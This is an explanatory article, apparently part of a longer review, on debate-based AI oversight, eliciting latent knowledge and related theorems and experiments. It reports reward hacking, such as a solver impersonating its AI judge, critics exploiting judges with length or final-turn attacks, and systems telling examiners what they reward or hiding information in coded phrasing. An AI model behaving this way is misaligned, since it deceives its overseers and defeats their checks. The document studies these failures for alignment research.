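Debates could still be useful, because an argument could be too long for any unaided person to understand but short enough for AI systems to write out and check. However, the argument might have to be small compared with the computation used to train the system, and some of what the system learns from that computation may have no supporting argument that short.

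### The same problem without a debate

*Iterated amplification*, a training method devised by Christiano, also relies on splitting questions. A person answers a hard question by dividing it into smaller ones, giving those to an AI model and combining the answers. A second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together. The person then repeats the process with the second model, so each new model imitates a larger tree of questions and answers. In the AXRP interview, Barnes used the example of choosing a holiday, which might split into questions about climate, flight prices and whether a passport is ready.

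Obfuscation arises here when a question splits into smaller ones that the model doesn't know how to answer. In the logic example, suppose a person asks an honest model about each of the 1,024 claims separately. Each claim has a 99.9% chance of being true, so the model's best answer is "yes" every time. The person combines these answers and concludes that *F* is true, although the model would have said "no" if asked about *F* directly. Splitting the question badly is enough to cause this, even without a dishonest debater. In the discussion under Barnes and Christiano's post, the reply to a question about amplification was that people can't always distinguish a tree of questions like this from a good one without unpacking all of it.

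### Objections and replies

One reader of the 2020 post proposed that the honest debater argue instead that the opponent's argument is obfuscated. According to the reply, this is the obvious next step, and it would work if the honest debater could convince the judge that any real flaw in an honest argument would be easy to find, as with the proof of the primality test. But the honest debater's suspicion may rest only on a feeling, gained from many physics problems, that one approach makes things messy and another keeps them clean. This is again knowledge learned from examples, which debate handles badly.

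Another reader thought that most bad arguments come instead from worldviews that are nearly consistent, in which each mistaken belief protects the others, so the two sides could never agree on whether a given step is valid. This may well be true of politics and religion, but it describes people who sincerely disagree, whereas in an obfuscated argument both debaters know that the conclusion is false.

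Judges could also decline to rule. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a version of debate that can end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case, so an obfuscated argument doesn't have to win. But debates where the honest argument is long and fragile would end undecided too, and a dishonest debater might settle for forcing a draw. Barnes told AXRP that the team worried about forced draws as much as about dishonest wins, because a method that always ends in a draw is useless.

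It is also unclear how often the problem would arise. The replies in 2020 pointed out that people may not be naturally good at building obfuscated arguments. AI systems might be better at it. In the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Barnes suggested that such arguments may be possible only in particular circumstances that people could learn to recognise. The debater has to spread the chance of error thinly over many claims. This is easy in arguments about the factors of a large number but may often be hard elsewhere, because a lie with that many parts might soon contradict itself.

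Irving replied that weak forms of obfuscation are probably common. When asked for the best of something, the answerer can give the best it has found so far, knowing that more work might find something better. An opponent with more computing time can often find the better answer, so one test is whether the result changes when the other side gets the extra time. Factoring is harder because there are no partial answers between finding no factor and finding one, and a little more time makes almost no difference. Irving thought somebody would have to show that gaps this wide occur only in problems with extra structure that a protocol could exploit.

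## Debate protocols designed to resist obfuscation

An obfuscated argument wins a debate because the honest debater has to point to the error but can't find it. Researchers have tried to change the rules so that the honest debater can either find the error easily or win without finding it.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, made the error easy to find. In its simplest form, their protocol has three steps:

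1. The first debater writes out all the work behind its answer, in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. The second debater points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, the second debater wins, and otherwise the first does.

An honest second debater can always find a false step, because it can predict what a person would say about each step and check them all. If the work took *T* steps, honest debaters need only slightly more than *T* steps of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge, who answers only one question.

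People don't always agree, so in another version the first debater predicts how their judgments will split. In one example, a researcher asks for a review of trials on caffeine and learning that excludes studies with clear flaws. The first debater excludes a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the second debater objects, human raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

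The number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the review if small shifts in people's answers can't add up to a large change in the result. But when a shift in people's answers changes the result by the same amount, the formula in the published protocol still gives about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the number of judgements grows than as a procedure to follow.

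A doctor who wanted three sentences would still read only three sentences, because the AI systems handle the full argument. After training, they could run the debate without a person, and the doctor would accept any answer that the second debater didn't dispute. The answerer has to do the extra work of writing everything out. In the earlier example, it expanded 1,000 steps of its own reasoning into a million steps that a person could judge.

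*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a system that has learned a quick rule from its training data. A version of that rule that a person could judge might be about as long as the data, so the answerer could have a correct short answer that it can't feasibly defend. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such cases as an open problem, along with judges who are wrong about some questions.

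### Setting the prover a problem with a known answer

Another way to try to keep the argument short is to test whether the first debater could know what it claims. Suppose that in the earlier debate about factoring, it says that the number has no prime factor in any of 100 ranges. The second debater can't tell which claim is false, so it multiplies two large primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of the first debater the same questions about the result. If the copy again says that no range contains a factor, the second debater can prove the copy wrong by revealing the primes.

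This works only if the second debater can invent solved problems that look exactly like the disputed ones. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives counterexamples from cryptography in which inventing even one solved problem is too hard. A reader asked why the copy couldn't just say "I don't know". The reply was that that answer would count against the first debater only if the two problems were similarly hard, and that nobody knew how to express that condition usefully. In medicine, it is also unclear how anyone would invent a solved problem that looks just like a real dispute about carriers' livers.

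### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the two debaters different jobs. The *prover* defends an answer by splitting it into subclaims. The *estimator* only has to say how likely each subclaim is, so it never has to find the flaw. The version of July 2026 works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is "yes".
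2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover splits the claim into subclaims. An agreed rule says how they combine, such as "the claim is true if most of them are".
4. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they go together. It can say, for example, that exactly one is false.
5. A calculation works out what these new probabilities imply about the claim and compares that with the estimator's earlier probability. If the figure has moved in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the move. If it has moved the other way, the prover loses.
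6. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim.
7. At the last level, a person judges the claim. The prover gains or loses the difference between the verdict and the estimator's probability, depending on whether it named the right direction.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also receives a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's first probability. The stakes rise at each level, so the estimator can't gain from an early lie that the prover exposes later.

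In an ordinary debate, the critic loses if nobody can find the flaw in the argument. In prover-estimator debate, the prover has to find a flaw in the estimator's probabilities, so it gains nothing from an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

### One hidden flaw among *q* subclaims

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with *q* subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives the whole claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim a 1/*q* chance of being the false one. These probabilities are consistent because one false subclaim makes the whole claim false, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison in step 5.

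With ten subclaims, the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one, says that 90% is too low, and a person judges it. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1. The other time it is false and the prover loses 0.9. For any *q*, the average gain is

(1 − 1/*q*) × 1/*q* − 1/*q* × (1 − 1/*q*) = 0.

If the prover says "too high", the signs reverse and the average is still zero. If the prover says "too low", the estimator usually loses a little, but never more than 1/*q*. If the prover then splits its chosen subclaim into ten in the same way, each smaller claim has a 1% chance of being the false one, and the usual loss falls to 1/*q*², or 0.01.

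The calculation changes if the prover knows where the flaw is, because it could then pick the false subclaim, say that 90% is too high, and gain 0.9. A reader raised this case in the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the first version. Irving replied that the estimator has to know what the prover knows. He thought this was achievable if the two were similar systems and the estimator could see the prover's reasoning or context, but not if the prover was a much stronger or very different model.

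### How much doubt an argument can absorb

The estimator's freedom to spread doubt over many subclaims also threatens honest provers. To limit the damage, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be *ρ-stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, when the estimator's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the resulting probability for the conclusion is off by at most ρ × ε. This must hold for every ε and every combination of errors.

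Their example is the claim that most of the scientific literature supports a drug, when two-thirds of the studies do. With 90 studies, 60 are favourable. The claim fails if 15 of those 60 are flawed, because 45 out of 90 is not a majority. To make the conclusion certain to fail while doubting each study as little as possible, an estimator can assume that 15 of the 60, chosen at random, are flawed. Each favourable study then has a 15/60 = 25% chance of being flawed. Doubt grows from 25% about each study to 100% about the conclusion, so ρ = 4.

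The same calculation works for other arguments:

| Argument | Doubt about each part that sinks the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 studies favour the drug, so most do | 25% | 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies favour the drug, so most do | 2% | 50 |
| 30 steps are all true, so the conclusion is | 3.3% | 30 |
| 720 of 1,000 patients benefited, so the drug helps most patients | 31% | 3.3 |
| Of 100 carriers, 30 came to harm and none benefited, so carriers shouldn't take it | 60% | 1.7 |

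The last row holds, even though 26 false records out of 1,000 were enough to reverse this advice in the earlier discussion of spot checks, because an honest prover can direct the debate to the 100 carriers. If 60% of their records were wrong and those patients had actually benefited, there would be 60 benefits and 12 harms, which cancel out at five points per harm. A lower error rate leaves the advice standing, as long as both sides accept the list of carriers. More generally, Li and colleagues point out that this measure lets a checker concentrate on the parts that matter, while ε-robustness treats all parts alike.

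### What the theorems guarantee

Let *d* be the depth of the debate, meaning the number of times the prover splits a claim. The main theorem has two halves. *Completeness* protects an honest prover. If it can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up, and its argument is ρ-stable at every level, its expected reward *R* against any estimator is

E[*R*] ≥ 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>.

*Soundness* protects the questioner. For every prover there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward over many questions to

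E[*R*] ≤ P(the prover's answer is right)/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η,

where η is a small number that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. A prover that is always right can therefore earn 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, and one that is always wrong can earn at most η. Soundness doesn't require stability, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by choosing a delicate argument.

The guaranteed reward shrinks quickly with depth. For ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, it is 1/4<sup>6</sup> = 1/4,096, while the last round can be worth almost 1 to either side. To ensure that a fully trained prover is wrong on less than 5% of questions, the theorem requires η to be a hundred times smaller than this reward, or 1/409,600.

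Such a small η makes the bound on the estimator's size very large. Making η ten times smaller makes the bound 100 times larger, and each extra subclaim per round multiplies it by about eight. Comparing 90 studies in one round would make the bound impractically large, so the prover would have to split them into small groups over several rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect training to need on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> debates before it gets a useful signal, which is 1,024 here. An ordinary recursive debate with ten subclaims per round, in which the critic guesses where the flaw is, would need on the order of 10<sup>5</sup>.

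The soundness proof limits what a doctor can conclude in two ways. First, it covers the average over many questions, so a prover may still do well with a particular wrong answer. Second, it shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof builds one by repeatedly comparing the estimator's guesses with the truth. Nobody could do that in practice, so developers would have to find such an estimator by ordinary training.

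The main theorem in the first version, from June 2025, relied on a faulty definition of stability. In that version, the estimator gave each subclaim a probability that could depend on whether the earlier ones were true. Beth Barnes understood the stability condition to mean that the error in a claim had to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. In the corrected version, the estimator describes all the subclaims of a round together, and errors may grow by a factor of ρ at each level. The stakes rise by the same factor so that lying early brings no advantage.

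### True answers that the protocol rejects

An honest prover can lose if its only argument is delicate. Take a debate with one split and the rewards set for ρ = 4, so that an honest prover should earn 1/4² = 0.0625. The prover's answer is true, but the estimator gives it a probability of 0, which saves the estimator that 0.0625. The estimator must now give the subclaims probabilities that fit with 0, or it will lose up to 0.25 in the comparison. How much doubt it needs depends on the argument:

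| | 60 of 90 studies | 30 necessary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the estimator gives each part | 75% | 96.7% |
| Estimator's saving from the false start | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Estimator's loss when a person confirms the part the prover picks | 0.25 | 0.033 |
| Does the lie pay? | No | Yes |

The prover with the 30-step argument tells the truth throughout but earns only about half the reward it should. Setting the rewards for ρ = 30 would remove the incentive for this lie, but the honest prover's guaranteed reward would fall to 1/900, or to 1/729,000,000 at depth 5.

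For the doctor, a rejected answer may therefore be false, or it may be true with only delicate support. Suppose the answerer says carriers shouldn't take the drug because the variant disables the enzyme that normally clears it, so the drug builds up and damages the liver. If every step has to hold, the protocol may reject this explanation even though all of it is true. The advice can still pass if the prover supports it with the carriers' records instead, but the doctor would then have well-supported advice without a certified reason for it.

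Li and colleagues see the restriction as natural, because people should be suspicious of an argument that depends on many uncertain judgements and fails if any of them is wrong. That seems right for a chain of 30 human judgements. But as Barnes pointed out in the discussion of the 2025 version, the restriction also excludes proofs in which every step has to be correct. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the original work on obfuscated arguments. The problem there was to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and the protocol rejects both. Irving agreed that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is.

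Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to make some delicate arguments more robust. The prover could give formal proofs of mathematical subclaims, which a computer can check, and leave only the less precise subclaims to debate. It could also support each subclaim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. If each piece is right 90% of the time, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time. But shared errors would make the vote less reliable, and the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent.

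Stability also doesn't prevent omissions. "The drug helps most patients" has a ρ of 3.3 in the table above, so an honest prover could easily defend it without mentioning the variant. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue more generally that a debate can reach the correct verdict and still leave the debaters free to choose which true claims to present and how to frame them. To catch the omission, someone would have to ask the debaters the right question, such as whether any group of patients should avoid the drug.

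### A simpler protocol with the same limit

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same kinds of argument that doesn't need an estimator:

1. The prover splits its claim and says which subclaims are true.
2. The critic calculates ρ for this split. If it is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once.
3. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, using odds that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues there.
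4. At the last level, a person judges whether the prover's answer is right.

For the 90 studies, the critic picks one of the 60 that the prover calls favourable, with each equally likely to be chosen. If the prover is lying about the majority, the critic has at least a 25% chance of picking a study the prover lied about. The critic only has to understand how the argument fits together, not which studies are bad.

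The newer protocol also gives each side an honest strategy that works whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover it faces, so developers would have to retrain it each time the prover changes. The newer protocol's guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average.

The protocol still has to be run many times. With ρ = 4 and five levels, one run catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/4<sup>5</sup> = 1/1,024, so a 95% chance of catching it takes about 3,070 runs, each with at most one human judgement. That is a lot of runs for a question about one drug, though far fewer than the 90<sup>5</sup>, or 5.9 billion, judgements needed to check every claim at the bottom. Delicate arguments still fail, because a prover who offers one loses in the first round.

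### How much a judge has to read

Much smaller figures appear in work by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, who count the bits of information a judge must inspect to decide a debate. One debater writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and the other names an operation that it says is wrong. If there are *s* operations, reading which one it named takes log<sub>2</sub> *s* bits. Checking it takes three more, for its two inputs and its output, so the total is

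log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3.

For a computation of a million operations, the judge reads about 23 bits. The researchers also prove that, for any problem that debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, they put this at around 20 bits, however complex the problem. This is close to the minimum for any question that depends on the whole input. If the computation took 10^18 operations (a million cubed), the formula above would give about 63 bits, which is still very little to read.

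These figures don't show that 20 human judgements would be enough for the doctor. Each bit counted is one symbol in a transcript, and the judge only has to check a simple logical operation, whereas deciding whether a clinical trial has a serious flaw can take an expert a day. The general result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the flaw in any obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens with realistic debaters and with questions that depend on human values.

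### A first test with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report the first attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, with a majority vote over repeated checks.

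Training ran for up to 100 rounds. In each round, the estimator learned to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts on the subclaims. The prover learned only every fifth round, so it had at most about 20 updates. Its reward encouraged it to find subclaims the estimator had misjudged and to split claims in ways that led to correct answers.

Neither model learned its role. The estimator's errors fluctuated, with at most a slight early improvement, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Larger Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the 8-billion model trained for four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion model, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50%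 at every level, even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that small models don't fully explain the failure and that there is a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn in training. Their evidence is too limited to separate these explanations. An experiment with a prover that can't split a claim sensibly can't show what happens when a capable prover splits one dishonestly, and 20 updates may be too few to teach the prover much. Guan and Hou themselves list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes.

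In the theory, the estimator's reward is the opposite of the prover's, and a person judges only the last claim. In the experiment, the estimator instead trained directly on the judge's verdicts. This should have made its task easier, so its failure to improve suggests that good probabilities for free-form claims may be hard to get. But the experiment didn't test the incentives in the theorem. It also included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it provides no evidence on whether the protocol resists obfuscation.

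For a better test, Guan and Hou recommend first training the estimator alone on a clean set of subclaims until its probabilities are reliable. They would then train a prover against it, and add hidden flaws only after that works. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Irving said that experiments since the original physics debates had been too weak to detect obfuscation, and that his team hoped to build datasets that probe it. Barnes wanted well-trained human judges and a demanding standard, such as reaching the right answer with very high reliability, rather than a small improvement over a baseline.

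Jacob Pfau proposed questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater would have to argue from a sense of which proof is more natural, and it is unclear what independent evidence could support that argument.

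## What passing shows when the system was trained to pass

The doctor can apply any of these checks to a finished system. But if a developer used a check in training, by rewarding the system every time it passed, then passing that check is much weaker evidence that the system's answers are faithful.

Suppose an honest reporter passes a round of follow-up questions 95% of the time, and a system that follows the instrumental policy but hasn't been trained on such questions passes 40% of the time. If the two are equally likely at the start, a pass raises the probability of honesty to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%. Now suppose the developer trains both systems on these questions until each passes 99% of the time. A pass then leaves the probability at 50%.

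Training on the check might have made a dishonest system honest, which would be better than catching it. But the system might have learned to pass without becoming honest, and passing doesn't show which happened.

Choosing among finished systems by whether they pass the check works like a small amount of training to pass it. If a developer builds ten dishonest versions and each independently has a 40% chance of passing, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will pass. If the developer then releases whichever version passes, the check has lost most of its value before the doctor asks the system anything.

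### Why the instrumental policy is easy to learn

In his 2020 essay on information that people can't check, Christiano gave a reason to expect the bad outcome. Applied to the drug, it goes like this:

1. Start with a model that has learned to predict things people can check, such as a patient's next blood test. To predict them well, it has built up knowledge of things people can't check, such as what the drug is doing in the liver.
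2. The model doesn't yet answer questions about the liver. An honest reporter needs extra machinery that finds the relevant knowledge inside the model and puts it into the questioner's words.
3. The developers reward correct answers where they can check, and plausible, consistent answers where they can't. The original model scores badly because it has no credible story about the liver, so training has to add something to it.
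4. The developers calculate the reward themselves. The reward for any answer is therefore something people can check, and the model is already good at predicting such things.
5. Training can therefore skip the translation machinery and add one small step, which replaces "What is happening in the liver?" with "Which answer to that question will get the highest reward?"

A weak model that chose its answers to score well would do badly, because it can't predict what the examiner rewards. A model that can predict this from what it has learned about its own training can score at least as well as an honest model, since it can give the honest answer whenever that answer scores best.

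Stricter checks don't reverse the argument. The developers might ask at three levels of detail, compare fresh copies and penalise every contradiction. This gets rid of models that lie clumsily, but the reward is still calculated from the checks, and a model that understands them can predict it. In Christiano's view, the two policies tie even when developers do everything right, and the developers then have little control over which one they end up with.

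Mistakes by the examiner break the tie in the wrong direction. Take 1,000 yes-or-no training questions to which the system knows all the answers:

| Examiner's marking | Honest reporter's score | Instrumental policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 mistakes at random | 980 | 980 on average |
| 20 mistakes that the system can predict | 980 | 1,000 |

An examiner who is always wrong about carriers of the gene variant will teach the system to be wrong about them too, whereas random mistakes can't be exploited. The discussion under *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* covers this problem and a subtler one about wording. Many different sentences can correctly answer the same question, so a system that has to match the examiner's choice of words must learn how the examiner thinks. One proposed remedy is to penalise an answer only when it is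 unambiguously worse than another, though the person who proposed this expected it to have many problems too.

### Replies to the argument

Christiano called the argument informal and thought there was a reasonable chance of getting around it. One possible way is that honesty may take less computation, because the instrumental policy works out what is true and then what to say, while an honest reporter needs only the first step. If honest answers got the highest score, training that favoured using less computation would favour honesty. However, developers rely on a preference for *simple* models to get good predictions, and giving that up might make their systems worse at everything else.

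Another possibility is to have each version of a model help check the next, starting with a weak one that may answer straightforwardly because it can't yet predict the examiner. Christiano was somewhat hopeful about this but worried that such schemes are brittle, and that people tend to be optimistic about them before anyone can test them. He was more sceptical of keeping the model ignorant of its training, since that protection weakens as the model gets smarter. He also briefly considered truth as a point of coordination between models, which the section on independent systems covers.

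He sounded more hopeful about checks in a later online discussion. He suggested that developers could keep adding them until the answers look coherent however a person investigates, including in ways not used in training. He thought very few policies would pass, and that honesty might be the easiest of them to learn. The other participant disagreed, because a system could be coherent and still be wrong to any degree, and roughly guessed that experiments on the idea had an over 80% chance of failing. A developer who holds back some checks for a final test is also assuming that a dishonest system will fail checks it wasn't trained on. A system that has only memorised the training checks will fail the new ones, but one that has learned to predict the examiner may pass them.

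### Trying to make honesty the easier policy

In their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to favour the honest reporter when both policies score equally well. They studied one version of the instrumental policy, the *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after watching the camera footage and gives that as its answer. They proposed penalising things the simulator seems to need, and for each penalty they looked for a case where it fails.

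| What training penalises | Why honesty might win | How the simulator might still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translating from a very large or alien model may be more complex still |
| Computation time | The simulator has to rerun human reasoning for each question, while the honest reporter looks up a result | Human reasoning may be cheap to imitate on the training questions |
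| Waiting for late results | The simulator needs the final footage, while the theft happens earlier | A thief who first disables the camera settles what people will believe before deciding whether to steal |

They found the computation penalty the most promising of these, because they couldn't rule out some well-chosen set of training questions on which answering honestly would always take less computation.

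They also considered penalising inconsistency between answers about different situations. Suppose two trials of the drug had nearly identical patients and results, but only one recorded who carried the gene variant. A system that attributes the result to the variant in one trial and to chance in the other is probably reporting what the examiner can see. To avoid being caught, a dishonest system would have to keep its answers consistent across every pair of situations the developers might compare, and at some point that might take more work than telling the truth.

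The system might learn to play what Christiano and colleagues call the "look consistent game". For example, it might say that the second trial used a less pure batch of the drug. The researchers suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. They also think it could sometimes be easy to find, since the game depends mostly on how people think and not on how complicated the world is. But they describe this argument as far from conclusive.

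A prize contest brought in 197 more proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* groups most of them into families and gives a counterexample to each family. One family requires answers to change gradually when the world changes gradually. For example, each thief in a series might put a fake picture in front of the camera twice as fast as the last, until one is too quick for the footage to show. An honest reporter would answer "stolen" every time, while the simulator would switch to "safe" at that point. But the model may store the world in a form where a small change can greatly alter the meaning. If it stores sentences, for instance, adding the word "not" reverses what they mean.

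Another family of methods rewards answers that help a second AI system with some task, on the theory that true information is more useful than a plausible story. The two systems could defeat this by using a code. The reporter could convey what it knows through its choice of phrasing, or through arbitrary answers to questions the examiner can't settle, even if its answers are false when read normally.

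These counterexamples show that a method could fail in some imaginable world, which is much easier than showing that it would fail on a real system. The goal of the 2021 report was to find a method that works however training shapes the model, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that one exists. A method that fails in the worst case might still be adequate for the systems people build.

### An impossibility theorem

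*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes part of this debate. It represents the world as a causal influence diagram, a network in which arrows run from causes to effects. Some points in the network are facts about the world, one is the system's answer and one is its reward. A fact is *observable* to someone who sees it directly and *latent* to someone who has to infer it.

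Their main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but no instrument records it, so it is latent for both the system and the developers. The developers can directly reward correct answers about temperature but not about sunshine, because a reward can depend only on things they observe.

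The system counts as *honest* if it gives the value it thinks most likely:

answer = the *y* that maximises *P*<sub>system</sub>(*Y* = *y* | what the system observes).

A system is *truthful* if its answer is correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that truthfulness and honesty coincide for a sufficiently capable system whose observations are enough to determine the answer. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to produce honesty.

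The trouble is that somebody has to decide which answers are true. For a latent fact, the examiner can only reward answers that match the examiner's own best guess:

reward = 1 if the answer is the *y* that maximises *P*<sub>examiner</sub>(*Y* = *y* | what the examiner observes), and 0 otherwise.

A system that always gives the examiner's best guess is an *evaluation simulator*. To see how it can pass for an honest system, suppose the examiner assumes that a dry day above 15°C is sunny, and that this happens to be right on every training day. The developers then use the system in a hotter country, where a dry day at 18°C is unusually cool and probably overcast:

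| Day | Honest system | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training: dry, 18°C | "Sunny" | "Sunny" |
| Training: wet, 9°C | "Not sunny" | "Not sunny" |
| Hotter country: dry, 18°C | "Not sunny" | "Sunny" |

Both systems get full marks in training, so no amount of marking could separate them.

Friedl and colleagues prove two results about this situation. They call a system *robustly capable* if it chooses the available answers that earn the most reward under every change of conditions the result covers.

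- If the examiner makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator.
- If the examiner makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions, training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, provided the training method is indifferent between systems that are robustly capable under the training conditions.

The second result is the impossibility theorem. Its proof is that honesty and simulation earn the same reward under all the training conditions, so a method that doesn't distinguish between equally successful systems could produce either one.

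### What the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that a training method cannot be guaranteed to produce an honest system if it judges systems only by their behaviour and has no preference between equally successful ones. This holds even if every mark the examiner gives is correct. The theorem does not establish how often training would go wrong. It applies both to a method that produces an honest system 999 times in 1,000 and to one that never does.

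Real training methods also tend to find some solutions more easily than others, and the penalties for complexity and computation are attempts to use this tendency. The theorem doesn't settle Christiano's question of whether the tendency favours honesty. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the system's internal workings, because two systems that give identical answers may compute them differently.

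The result about predictable mistakes is more worrying in practice, since human examiners certainly make them. Its conclusion is unhedged and covers every robustly capable system. But such a system pursues the reward perfectly under any change of conditions, and real systems don't. The result also assumes that the answer doesn't affect the fact in question, which excludes published forecasts that change what people do.

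The theorem's setting is easier than the doctor's in some ways. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so translating between their concepts loses nothing. Their definition of honesty also covers only a single best guess. A system that is 30% confident that the drug harms carriers would count as honest if it said flatly that the drug doesn't harm them. A doctor may need to know about that 30% chance, as the earlier example about certainty showed.

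### What happens when a model trains against a judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to satisfy an AI judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one AI model rewards another. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

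They compared three kinds of training:

1. **Judge alone.** The model writes a solution, the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct, and the reward is the share of votes in favour.
2. **Debate.** The same model also plays a critic, which reads the solution and argues against it before the judge votes. The critic's reward is the share of votes against.
3. **Answer key.** The reward depends on whether the final answer matches the known one.

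The researchers used the answer key to measure accuracy for all three kinds of training, but the first two never had access to it during training. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. With debate, accuracy took longer to peak and then stayed near that level.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
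| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that the accuracy lasted. A developer without an answer key sees only the reward and can't tell from it when to stop training.

The model trained against the judge alone learned to write comments in its solutions as if it were the judge. It did this about 90% of the time 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained by debate didn't develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed.

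Two other changes resembled checks from earlier sections, and both did worse than the judge alone. The model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions to the same problem. When the model had to write its solution in numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and fell quickly, perhaps because the format interfered with the mathematics.

The critic in the debates also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which kept the training stable but may have stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors. They think a critic will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned to attack them because it was rewarded for winning.

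In one test, rewards also overrode an instruction to give wrong answers. The solver followed it at first, and sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. Later in training it ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a solver with normal instructions. This is encouraging, but an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a tendency the model has learned.

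In a plain-language summary with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that a system trained hard against *any* fixed judge, however intelligent, will learn to exploit the judge's flaws unless something else in the training prevents it. They tolerate a dishonest critic because developers would keep only the solver's first answer from the debate, so the critic can act like a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt. A dishonest critic can still help produce good solutions, but a doctor who wants to read the critique would need it to be honest.

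### Better answers with worse verdicts

In July 2026, Wells and colleagues reported a similar experiment. They trained Qwen3-30B to propose and criticise solutions to competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposals became more accurate during training, and debate did better than training against the weak judge alone, but the judge got worse. In the longer version of the debate, its agreement with the answer key fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected correct solutions.

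The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. Sometimes it called a solution correct in its first turn and then attacked it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics also worked on a stronger judge, but more slowly.

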